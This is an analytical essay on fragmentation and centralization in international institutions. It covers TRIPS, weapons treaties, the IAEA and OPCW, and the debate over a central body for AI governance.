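The best-known regime shift produced TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The main patent treaty before TRIPS, the Paris Convention of 1883, left governments a great deal of freedom. South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) gives the account of Carlos Correa, who led the Argentine commission that instructed the country's negotiators. He says that when the TRIPS talks began, more than 50 countries granted no patents on medicines, and Italy had granted them only since 1978. A patent lasted seven years in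 India and as little as one year in another country.

Developing countries wanted even looser rules. They complained that foreigners held most of the patents in their territory without transferring any technology. At Brazil's request, the UN's economic department, its trade and development body (UNCTAD) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) prepared a report on the problem. The report came out in 1975 and recommended revising the patent system.

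Two long negotiations followed. At WIPO, developing countries tried to amend the Paris Convention to make it easier for governments to issue compulsory licences, which let others make a patented product without the patent holder's consent. Industrialized countries blocked the changes. Developing countries also sought an international code on the transfer of technology, sponsored by UNCTAD, but those talks failed, partly because governments disagreed about which business practices the code should treat as restrictive.

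American companies, meanwhile, wanted much stricter rules. Their lobbyists blamed the US trade deficit on foreigners who copied American inventions, and Correa doubts there would have been a TRIPS agreement without the drug industry. By the mid-1980s, according to Drahos and Braithwaite, American business had lost patience with WIPO. A commentary from the South Centre (2025) surmises that industrialized countries moved intellectual property to trade talks because each country had one vote at WIPO. The timing fits this guess, since the WIPO conference had failed only a couple of years before trade ministers met at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986 to launch a new round of negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

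The trade system also let negotiators exchange concessions on different subjects, which was difficult at WIPO. Developing countries cared most about selling their farm products and textiles. They resisted broad intellectual property rules because they feared that an enforceable agreement would make richer countries' technological lead permanent. They gave way when industrialized countries made clear that they would otherwise make no concessions on agriculture and textiles.

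This resembles the last row of the table, because industrialized countries had found a better forum for themselves and also left other countries worse off if they refused to follow. When the round ended, the United States and the European Community joined the new WTO and withdrew from the old GATT. A developing country that rejected TRIPS could not keep its access to their markets by staying in the old agreement.

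Correa concludes that coercion explains the outcome better than negotiation between equals. He took part for one of the countries that lost, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the agreement did require far more of poor countries than the old treaties had. It set a minimum patent term of 20 years and required patents on medicines. The WTO could also authorise trade sanctions against members that lost a dispute and failed to comply. In *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, Sell (2010) describes the domestic changes the agreement required as profound and costly.

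Developing countries then tried the same strategy. Laurence Helfer, a legal scholar who contributed to Alter and Meunier's collection, describes how they raised intellectual property in institutions whose mandates were closer to their interests, including those for biodiversity, seeds, public health and human rights. For example, they encouraged the World Health Organization to address the balance between patents and access to medicines. They then cited these institutions' statements at the WTO and negotiated to add exceptions to its rules. In Doha in 2001, WTO members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health, and confirmed that each member could issue compulsory licences.

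Scholars disagree about how much this achieved. Alter and Meunier, drawing on Helfer, accept that TRIPS itself was not fundamentally relaxed. They argue that developing countries still secured more flexibility than American and European companies wanted, and could better resist pressure to sign stricter bilateral agreements. Daniel Drezner, whose essay closes the collection, calls such gains "ephemeral". He points out that the United States put stricter patent rules into bilateral trade agreements after Doha, and that the European Commission warned Thailand to make less use of compulsory licences.

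Drezner relies partly on 2006 reports by Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières that found the 2001 Doha Declaration had not delivered affordable medicines to developing countries. Both organizations were campaigning for cheaper drugs, and five years is a short time to judge a change in patent law. But his evidence shows that a weak state can win in a multilateral forum and then lose much of that gain in a bilateral one.

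### Who gains from having several forums

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states gain most from fragmentation and promote it for that reason. When each institution covers a narrow subject, weaker states have fewer chances to form coalitions across subjects, for instance by trading votes on patents for votes on fisheries. Unclear boundaries between institutions also make it harder for courts and other legal bodies to reconcile the rules. Because fragmentation looks accidental, nobody holds powerful states responsible for it.

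Drezner reaches a similar conclusion by asking why institutions would restrain a powerful state. A single clear rule helps restrain powerful states because everyone can see when a government breaks it, and the government's reputation suffers. If several rules apply, a government that breaks one can claim to be following another. Keeping track of several rules also takes lawyers and technical experts, and rich countries have more of both. Drezner concludes that all governments can shop for a forum, but only great powers can enforce the outcome they prefer when institutions conflict.

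Trade in steel shows why governments need expertise to work in several forums. After steel imports surged in 1998, the United States negotiated separately with Japan, South Korea and Russia. Governments also worked on steel subsidies in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, and brought disputes over steel to the WTO. Christina Davis, another contributor to the collection, observes that many developing countries lack the staff to take part in every forum. They cope by sharing information, taking advice from campaign groups and using a centre in Geneva that helps them with WTO cases. She also suspects that governments have a real choice of forum less often than scholars think.

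Alter and Meunier think complexity favours different sides in different cases. In their collection, powerful states gain in some cases and weaker states or campaigners gain in others. Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal argue that a government usually keeps using a familiar institution while the results are tolerable. If the results become too poor, it looks at other existing institutions, then tries to change one, and creates a new one only as a last resort. Their argument helps explain why even weak states can shop for forums, since choosing an existing forum takes far fewer resources than founding one.

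TRIPS supports parts of both arguments. Industrialized countries benefited from having more than one institution, because they needed an alternative to WIPO. But they secured their gains by putting patents, farm goods and textiles into one strong organization with a single dispute procedure. Weaker states therefore have reason to worry about centralization too, if powerful states decide what the central institution covers and what everyone else must accept to join.

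### Weaker states change forums on weapons

In the disputes over landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, smaller states rather than military powers made most of the moves between forums, which suggests that powerful states are not the only ones that benefit from such moves. The smaller states usually left, or threatened to leave, a forum that worked by consensus, where a single military power could block an agreement.

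Landmines came under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention and to sign it in Ottawa by the end of the following year. The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the new treaty.

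More than 160 states eventually joined the Ottawa treaty, and they destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Most members had little need for mines or faced no immediate invasion, so their commitment was not seriously tested until 2025, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Canada's change of forum had produced a much stronger rule than consensus would have allowed, but it could not keep states in the treaty once they decided they needed mines.

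Supporters of a nuclear ban also changed forums. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed body in Geneva that negotiates disarmament treaties, works by consensus and had produced none since the 1990s. In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations in New York, under rules that did not let any single state block a treaty. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

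No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or dismantled a warhead because of it. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons harder to justify, as they believe the Ottawa treaty did for mines, but this would take decades to show. In the earlier calculation, the nuclear powers' fallback was already high, and a treaty adopted without them left their arsenals unchanged. The majority therefore gained little bargaining power from being able to create one.

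Governments have so far kept the main negotiations on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. These weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving the individual strike. Governments have discussed them there for more than a decade, but many have also used the UN General Assembly to press for faster progress. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

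The convention's members held their review conference in Geneva a few weeks later. A group of government experts had already settled on elements of a possible agreement but had left open whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters).

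The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and urged states to act on the 163 countries' call.

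Pressure from New York may have helped win the mandate, since military powers have some reason to keep the subject in a forum where they have a veto. Its effect is hard to judge because the expert group's own work pointed in the same direction. The majority could still take the negotiations to the General Assembly, or to a separate conference like the one in Oslo, and would probably get a stricter treaty there. But that treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out.

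## The arguments for a central institution

A government that dislikes the rules in one forum can often take the subject to another. A central institution would make this harder, because it would govern the whole subject and leave few other forums to turn to. Its supporters also expect it to have more authority, cost less and produce rules that don't contradict one another. In 2020, three researchers weighed these arguments as they apply to governing AI.

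### The framework of Cihon, Maas and Kemp

In 2019, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, researchers at institutions in Oxford, Copenhagen and Cambridge, joined four colleagues in asking a UN panel for specialized, centralized agencies to coordinate AI policy. They were more cautious in a February 2020 conference paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, where they asked what the history of international agreements suggests. In a journal article that December, *Fragmentation and the Future*, they drew on environmental, trade and security regimes and applied the argument to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

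They leave open what a central body would do. It might cover only high-risk uses, such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, or regulate the computing hardware that nearly all AI depends on. The conference paper weighs six considerations.

| Consideration | Effect on the case for centralization | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of the WTO |
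| Efficiency and participation | For | Hundreds of environmental agreements strained the governments that had to attend and report |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | The trade round that created the WTO took 91 months |
| Breadth against depth | Against | The Paris Agreement imposed few legal duties so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved patents to the WTO, and campaigners moved landmines to Ottawa |
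| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on how the institution is designed. An adaptable, powerful institution with a manageable mandate could do good. A badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because its presence would block better attempts. They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being. They wanted someone, perhaps the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to monitor whether the institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions coordinate, and whether any of them fills the gaps.

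The verdict is reasonable but difficult to test. If every failure of a central body is blamed on bad design, no failure can count against centralization. The verdict becomes useful only once someone specifies which design features matter and shows that they made the difference in real cases.

### What a handful of cases can establish

Cihon and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the considerations. One case is enough to show that something can happen. The WTO, for example, shows that governments will sometimes accept binding rulings from a central body. But a handful of cases can't show how often central bodies succeed, because nobody has counted the ones that failed or the ones that governments tried to found and couldn't.

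The cases also differ in much besides centralization. Trade has one dominant institution and environmental policy has hundreds, but trade also gives governments something to exchange and has had US backing for most of the postwar period. Comparing the two therefore cannot isolate the effect of centralization. The WTO can also support both sides of the argument, since the table lists it as evidence of authority and the negotiations that created it as evidence of slowness.

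The Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that people who propose international institutions for AI list many models from other fields but seldom examine whether those models are relevant. To learn from the WTO or a weapons inspectorate, one has to work out what made it effective and whether that also applies to AI.

### Authority over states and other institutions

One argument for a central institution is that it would have more authority than several separate bodies. It would concentrate control over rules and information that those bodies would otherwise share. Its members would then find it harder to ignore, since they couldn't play it off against a rival. Other institutions would also adjust their own rules to avoid conflicting with it.

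The WTO is the best evidence for all three arguments. Members accept nearly all of its agreements as a package, which is how its patent rules came to bind developing countries. The most-favoured-nation rule requires each member, with some exceptions, to offer every other member the treatment it gives its best partner. Under the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since 1995, rulings have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects them, and they can be enforced with trade sanctions.

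Cihon and colleagues describe the WTO's influence on other institutions as a "chilling effect". They take the idea from the political scientist Robyn Eckersley, who argued in 2004 that environmental negotiators avoided trade measures, or even discussing them, for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. The long fight over a savings clause in the Biosafety Protocol fits her account. Cihon and colleagues add that this effect was absent from international trade before the WTO existed. That seems too strong, because in 1987, eight years before the WTO opened, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol drafted their trade sanctions narrowly to avoid breaching trade rules.

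Environmentalists saw the chilling effect as a harm. It shows that a central institution can gain authority for its own subject at the expense of others. A central body for a dangerous technology might likewise prevail over commercial secrecy or free trade, and whether this is welcome depends on how good its rules are.

The WTO also probably does not owe its authority to being central. Oberthür and Gehring (2004), in *Reforming International Environmental Governance*, argue that its strength comes from its decision-making, above all its procedure for settling disputes, and that turning the GATT into an organization did not by itself add much capacity to govern. The GATT already covered most world trade in goods, so the new procedure probably explains much of the WTO's added authority. A regime without a large organization can have strong procedures too. For instance, the parties to the Montreal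 Protocol can vote by qualified majority to tighten the limits on chemicals they already control, and the decision binds the minority.

Events at the WTO then showed how much its authority depended on its strongest member. The WTO's written powers did not change, but the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to sit. A government that loses a case can therefore stall by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal. In 2020, some members, including the European Union and China, agreed on a substitute for appeals among themselves.

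Cihon and colleagues presented their paper two months after the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working. They acknowledge in general terms that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support and may simply have been instruments of state power. If so, a central institution for AI would have authority only as long as the leading AI powers wanted it to.

### Lower costs and easier participation

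Every institution needs a secretariat, meetings and experts, and asks its members for reports. A government that wants a say in several institutions has to send someone to each one's meetings. Supporters of centralization argue that institutions duplicate much of this work, and that merging them would remove the duplication and let poorer governments and campaign groups take part in more decisions.

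Environmental policy has a lot of duplication, and lawyers speak of "treaty congestion". Oberthür and Gehring cite a count of more than 125 separate environmental regimes in the early 1990s, with about five new agreements a year after that. Konrad von Moltke had a list of more than 500 agreements and was not sure it was complete, according to a preface to *Global Environmental Governance* (2006) by Najam, Papa and Taiyab. Many of the secretariats are small, short of money and far apart, partly because governments competed to host them. Cihon and colleagues saw similar duplication beginning in AI. Simultaneous meetings in different parts of the world were hard on campaign groups, and each organization had to hire its own machine learning experts.

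Merging institutions would remove only some of these burdens. One secretariat could handle translation and collect a single report from each country, but ozone chemistry and endangered species would still need separate specialists. A central organization also holds many meetings. The WTO has one headquarters but dozens of committees and working groups, and some of its smallest members have no permanent office in Geneva.

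The possible savings are also small beside the cost of dealing with the problem. Daniel Esty, a lawyer who supports a global environmental organization, compared budgets in *Articulation between the various levels of government* (2004). He put the annual budget of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) at about $60 million and that of the US federal government's environmental programmes at about $30 billion. Merging secretariats would not close a gap of that size. Oberthür and Gehring see no reason why rich countries would pay more just because several treaties had become one organization.

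Lower costs are therefore a modest benefit. They would matter most where the institutions do nearly the same work and depend on the same few experts, as may be true for AI.

### Coherent policy

When two institutions govern the same activity, each can undermine the other's aim while pursuing its own. A central institution could notice and settle the conflict. The main example in Cihon and colleagues' paper is hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which were used in refrigerators and air conditioners, because they destroyed ozone. Manufacturers replaced many of them with HFCs, which don't deplete ozone but can warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 listed HFCs among the gases that industrialized countries had to limit. A firm that followed ozone policy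 could therefore add to the emissions that climate policy was meant to cut.

From 2009 several governments proposed to limit HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, which had a good record with similar chemicals and a fund to help developing countries. China, India and Brazil resisted, arguing among other things that HFCs did not harm the ozone layer and so belonged in the climate talks. On 15 October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties adopted an amendment that will reduce the production and use of HFCs by more than 80 percent over about three decades. It entered into force in 2019. Cihon and colleagues date the Kigali Amendment to 2015, but in November of that year the parties had only agreed, in Dubai, to work towards an amendment.

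The conflict did less damage than this summary suggests. CFCs also warm the climate, most of them more strongly than the HFCs that replaced them, so the switch was probably good for the climate at first. The harm came later, as the use of air conditioning grew. It is also unclear how much sooner a central institution would have acted. Opponents could not have argued that the subject belonged elsewhere, but China and India also worried about the cost of the alternatives, and would have done so in any forum. Fragmentation may well have delayed action by several years, but not by the whole period from 1987 to 2016.

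Governments also solved the problem without a central institution, by extending one elemental regime to cover chemicals outside its original purpose. This fits Oberthür and Gehring's finding that serious tensions between environmental institutions are fairly rare and that governments have handled them fairly well. Oberthür and Gehring acknowledge exceptions, such as the Kyoto Protocol's rules on forests, which could reward a country for planting fast-growing trees where a natural forest with far more species had stood. But they argue that a shared headquarters would not resolve this conflict if separate groups of negotiators still made the climate and biodiversity rules.

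### The dispute over a World Environment Organization

Researchers and politicians had already argued over centralization for decades in environmental policy, where many wanted a counterpart to the WTO. Esty proposed a global environmental organization in 1994 and later developed the case with Maria Ivanova. By 2000, its supporters included Renato Ruggiero, a former head of the WTO, and leading politicians in France and Germany.

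Frank Biermann, who later led the work classifying kinds of fragmentation, was one of the main academic supporters of a central environmental institution. In *Institutional reform of international environmental policy* (2000), he and Udo Simonis proposed a World Environment and Development Organization that would absorb UNEP and the larger treaty secretariats. It would coordinate environmental policy, help developing countries pay for it, and publish comparisons of how well governments kept their promises. Decisions would need majorities among both industrialized and developing countries, so that neither group could outvote the other.

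Biermann and Simonis opposed giving the organization power to punish states. They pointed to the Hague Declaration of 1989, in which 24 countries called for an authority on the atmosphere that could act without unanimous consent. France was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to sign it. They also thought that sanctions would in practice be used against developing countries, which would refuse to join or weaken the standards. Their organization would therefore have less authority over states than the WTO, which had inspired much of the debate.

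Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar and former head of the biodiversity convention's secretariat, argued against such proposals in *Stunting Green Progress* (2000), an article in the *Financial Times*. He wrote that environmental problems are too varied for one agency, since methods for fighting global warming don't help to conserve endangered species. He thought that treaties lacked enforcement because governments could not agree on how to enforce them, and that a new agency would not change that. Developing countries also feared that the agency would impose conditions on them, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had. In *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance* (2000), he added that a new organization would become another layer on top of the existing ones rather than replace them.

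Adil Najam called such reforms "organizational tinkering" in the title of his chapter for *A World Environment Organization*, a volume that Biermann co-edited. Najam, Papa and Taiyab later argued that the environmental system needed reform because it had outgrown its original design, and that governments should improve its existing parts. Charnovitz (2002), in a paper also titled *A World Environment Organization*, took a middle position. He found some of the arguments for an organization compelling and others weak, and thought full centralization was impossible.

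Oberthür and Gehring made the most systematic case against it, based on three possible designs:

- An organization like the UN would put the existing treaties under one roof but leave their negotiations separate. It might save some money on secretariats but would change little else.
- An organization like the WTO would merge the negotiations into large rounds, so that governments could trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. The talks would become far more complicated, and a government that opposed one part of the package would have a reason to reject all of it.
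- An organization like the European Union would take decisions by majority vote and enforce them. This could work, but they saw no sign that governments outside Europe would give up so much power.

They concluded that such an organization could not be realistic, significant and beneficial all at once.

Their explanation of why trade is different matters more for dangerous technologies than the three designs do. Trade rules provide a club good, a benefit that members can deny to outsiders. If a country keeps its market closed, the others can close theirs to it. Environmental rules mostly provide a collective good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute. No government can threaten to destroy the ozone layer unless the United States cuts its carbon emissions, because it would hurt itself at least as much. Even a highly centralized environmental organization would therefore lack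 the WTO's main way of putting pressure on its members.

The argument has limits, because governments can attach a club good to a collective one, as they did in the Montreal Protocol by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside. But it still gives a reason to ask what any proposed central institution could withhold from a government that refused to cooperate.

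Governments never created the organization. In 2012 they decided to open UNEP's governing body to every UN member, but UNEP remained a programme rather than an independent agency. Proposals continued, including *Towards a Global Environment Agency* (Dahl, 2021).

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Two central institutions already deal with weapons that could kill on a very large scale. The older is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its right to inspect comes mostly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Treaty members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the agency and let it inspect them. In return, the treaty promises them a club good, access to civilian nuclear technology.

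Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and take samples. They try to detect in time whether a state has diverted enough for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. At first they mostly visited places that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting for years. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary.

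The IAEA cannot force its way into a building. If its board of 35 governments finds that a state has broken its obligations, the board can suspend assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can then veto sanctions. Those five are also the nuclear powers the NPT recognizes, and the agency does not inspect their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites.

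South Africa was a success for the agency. The government secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then compared the country's nuclear material with the records of its enrichment plants. After President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in 1993, they also checked the evidence that the government had taken the weapons apart. They found no sign that it had kept anything back. Their work gave other governments, which had good reason to doubt South Africa's word, grounds to accept it. But South Africa had already decided to disarm, and it let the inspectors see what they asked for.

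In 1992, samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had done its technical job well. The next year it demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, opposed them. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

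The IAEA is one of many institutions that govern nuclear technology. Governments that export nuclear equipment set common rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The European Union has its own inspectors, as do Argentina and Brazil jointly, and a separate organization in Vienna monitors nuclear tests. The United States and Russia negotiated limits on their arsenals directly. Inspection is the only function that is highly centralized in the IAEA, which is otherwise the hub of a regime complex.

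### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is more central to its field. It administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and bans the weapons for all of its 193 members, with no exception for great powers. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries that have not joined. Members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which makes access to that trade a club good. Other institutions have smaller roles. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, coordinates controls on chemicals and equipment, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate reports of chemical weapons use.

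OPCW inspectors monitor the destruction of declared weapons and visit industrial plants that handle listed chemicals. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member's territory. The accused government can limit what the inspectors see but can't refuse them entry, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. No government has requested one in more than 25 years, perhaps because each fears a request in return. When a member breaks the rules, the others can suspend some of its rights or take the matter to the Security Council, but the OPCW has no enforcement powers of its own.

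Its greatest success is the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors verified the work, and the United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023. Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of the total. They had agreed in 1990, before the convention existed, to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had.

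The OPCW's clearest failure was in Syria, though its work there began well. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to strike. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention. Inspectors arrived 17 days after the agreement, in the middle of a civil war. By the following summer they had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syria had not declared everything, and in April 2017 its air force used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN-OPCW team blamed the government. That November, Russia used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate.

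No member of the OPCW has a veto, and in 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, with Russia opposed, to let the organization itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The OPCW later attributed several attacks to Syria, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. This was the strongest penalty they had imposed on any member, but it did not make Syria reveal its remaining weapons. Inspectors gained real cooperation only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

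### Centralization or great-power agreement

Syria offers a rough test of how much a central institution depends on agreement among the major powers. The OPCW was applying the same convention to the same country in 2013 and 2017. In 2013 Russia and the United States agreed on what should happen, and Syria gave up most of its weapons within a year. By 2017 they disagreed, and the OPCW could only report what Syria had done. North Korea was similar: the IAEA found the evidence, but the permanent members of the Security Council did not agree to act on it. An analysis in Lawfare of the two bodies' disputes with Iran, Syria and Russia concludes that such institutions have important functions but also clear limits.

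Iran is a newer example. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations, with Russia and China voting against. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed them nine days later. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. The great powers had not agreed on how to enforce the rules, so Israel and the United States imposed their own policies by force, and inspectors saw less than before.

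Great-power agreement is not enough on its own, however. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but the Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union went on developing such weapons in secret until defectors revealed it. For chemical weapons, the OPCW was able to confirm the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes, which nobody could have done for biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because a biological programme is easier to hide and governments concluded the chemical treaty two decades later, after the Cold War had ended. Inspectors can also miss things. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, and months later its agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

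Central inspectors probably make an agreement among great powers easier to carry out and harder to break unnoticed, but they can't replace it. When the powers agree, trained staff with an accepted method can start within weeks, as they did in Syria. If the powers later disagree, the inspectors can still establish facts that other governments believe, as long as a majority can authorize the work. The OPCW could keep naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria because its members decide by majority vote, whereas a single veto ended the Security Council's own investigation. This difference supports Cihon and colleagues' emphasis on institutional design.

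The record therefore gives good reason to put inspection in one body with its own staff and laboratories, which is a narrower kind of centralization than many admirers of the two institutions have in mind. There is much less reason to expect that a central body could make a great power comply, or that export controls, arms reductions and enforcement would work better if they moved into it.

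## The arguments against a central institution

Opponents of centralization expect any new central institution to face delays like the OPCW's. Diplomats in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which established the OPCW, for more than a decade before they finished the text in 1992, and it entered into force only in 1997. Opponents also argue that a central institution adapts badly once it exists and has to choose between strict rules and a wide membership.

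### Slowness

A technology may spread before the rules for it are ready. While governments negotiate, the states and companies that already have the technology develop their own practices, which are then hard to undo. A small group of like-minded governments working informally can often agree sooner. Cihon and colleagues expect talks to be hardest when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or when some governments and companies know much more than others. They think both conditions hold for AI.

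One of their examples is the Kyoto Protocol, which they say took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The second figure is closer to seven, since governments adopted the protocol in December 1997 and it took effect in February 2005. The wait was caused by the protocol's ratification rule, which required 55 countries, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could not reach the threshold without Russia, which ratified in late 2004. A lower threshold would have brought the protocol into force sooner, but with fewer emissions covered.

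The other example is trade. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, involved 125 countries and took 91 months, about eleven times as long, to cut tariffs by 38 percent.

The number of countries may explain some of the difference. Nineteen countries form 171 possible pairs of negotiators and 125 form 7,750, though most pairs never need to bargain separately. But the subjects changed too. The 1947 talks dealt with tariffs, while the Uruguay Round also covered services, farm subsidies, patents and dispute settlement. A government can cut a tariff with a single decision, as ECIPE's *Top down support for bottom up trade liberalisation* (2014) points out, but a rule on services has to distinguish legitimate regulation from hidden protectionism. The G20's *Advancing the MTS* (2015), a discussion paper on the trading system, observes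 that successive rounds took longer but also achieved more.

The figures come from *Why is it so difficult?* (Martin and Messerlin, 2007), which concludes that the trade system coped reasonably well with its growing membership and the complexity of its agreements. A more important difficulty was that rich countries had few industrial tariffs left to offer in exchange for other concessions.

A better test would compare one large negotiation with several small ones on the same subject. The WTO's next round, launched in Doha in 2001, comes close. It stalled, but over roughly the next fifteen years most members lowered their trade barriers substantially through bilateral and regional agreements, or on their own. An earlier case also supports the argument about slowness. In 1947 governments were planning an International Trade Organization with much wider powers, but the US Congress never approved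 its charter. The tariff agreement, intended as a stopgap, governed trade for almost five decades.

Some institutions have formed quickly, however. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in October 2013, and it opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. China had the money to start it and did not need everyone's consent. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in nine months, although they were building on a framework convention from 1985.

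The response to the Chernobyl disaster was faster still. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. That summer, government experts meeting at the IAEA took about four weeks to draft a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Governments adopted it in September and it entered into force in October. It helped that the duty was modest and that the accident had caused widespread fear, but it also helped that a central organization already had a staff and a place to meet. So although centralization can delay the founding of an institution, it can also help governments act faster once the institution exists.

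### Brittleness

A central institution can also become useless when the problem changes, because institutions are path-dependent: early choices make later changes harder. Founding an organization takes long negotiations that members are reluctant to repeat. Officials and companies then learn its procedures and invest in following its rules, and each country that adopts those rules gives the others another reason to keep them. Members may therefore keep a mediocre institution because replacing it seems more trouble than it is worth.

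The International Labour Organization shows how hard a central institution can be to reform. Employers and trade unions have voted there alongside governments since 1919, and in the 1990s the organization had great trouble changing how it made rules and who could take part. But path dependence can also occur without a central institution. The Kyoto Protocol took its use of targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had taken it from an agreement on air pollution, so one early choice shaped later, separate treaties.

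Cihon and colleagues add that failure does more damage when one institution handles everything, because a prominent failure could discredit later proposals. They argue that a regime complex would fail to the same extent only if all its parts broke down at once.

The last claim depends on whether the institutions do the same job. Suppose five bodies each have a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of one another. If any one of them could do the whole job, the chance that all five fail is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2 percent. But if each has a separate job and all five jobs are necessary, the chance that the whole system works is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, compared with 70 percent for a single body equally likely to fail. These numbers are invented, and real failures are seldom independent, because a quarrel between great powers can paralyse several institutions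 at once.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies or states it is supposed to control. Centralization may make this easier, since a lobbyist has to win over only one organization. Cihon and colleagues cite corporate influence at the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Critics alleged that advisers with ties to drug companies affected the WHO's decisions, but an independent review in 2011 found no evidence of commercial influence. The review did criticise the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

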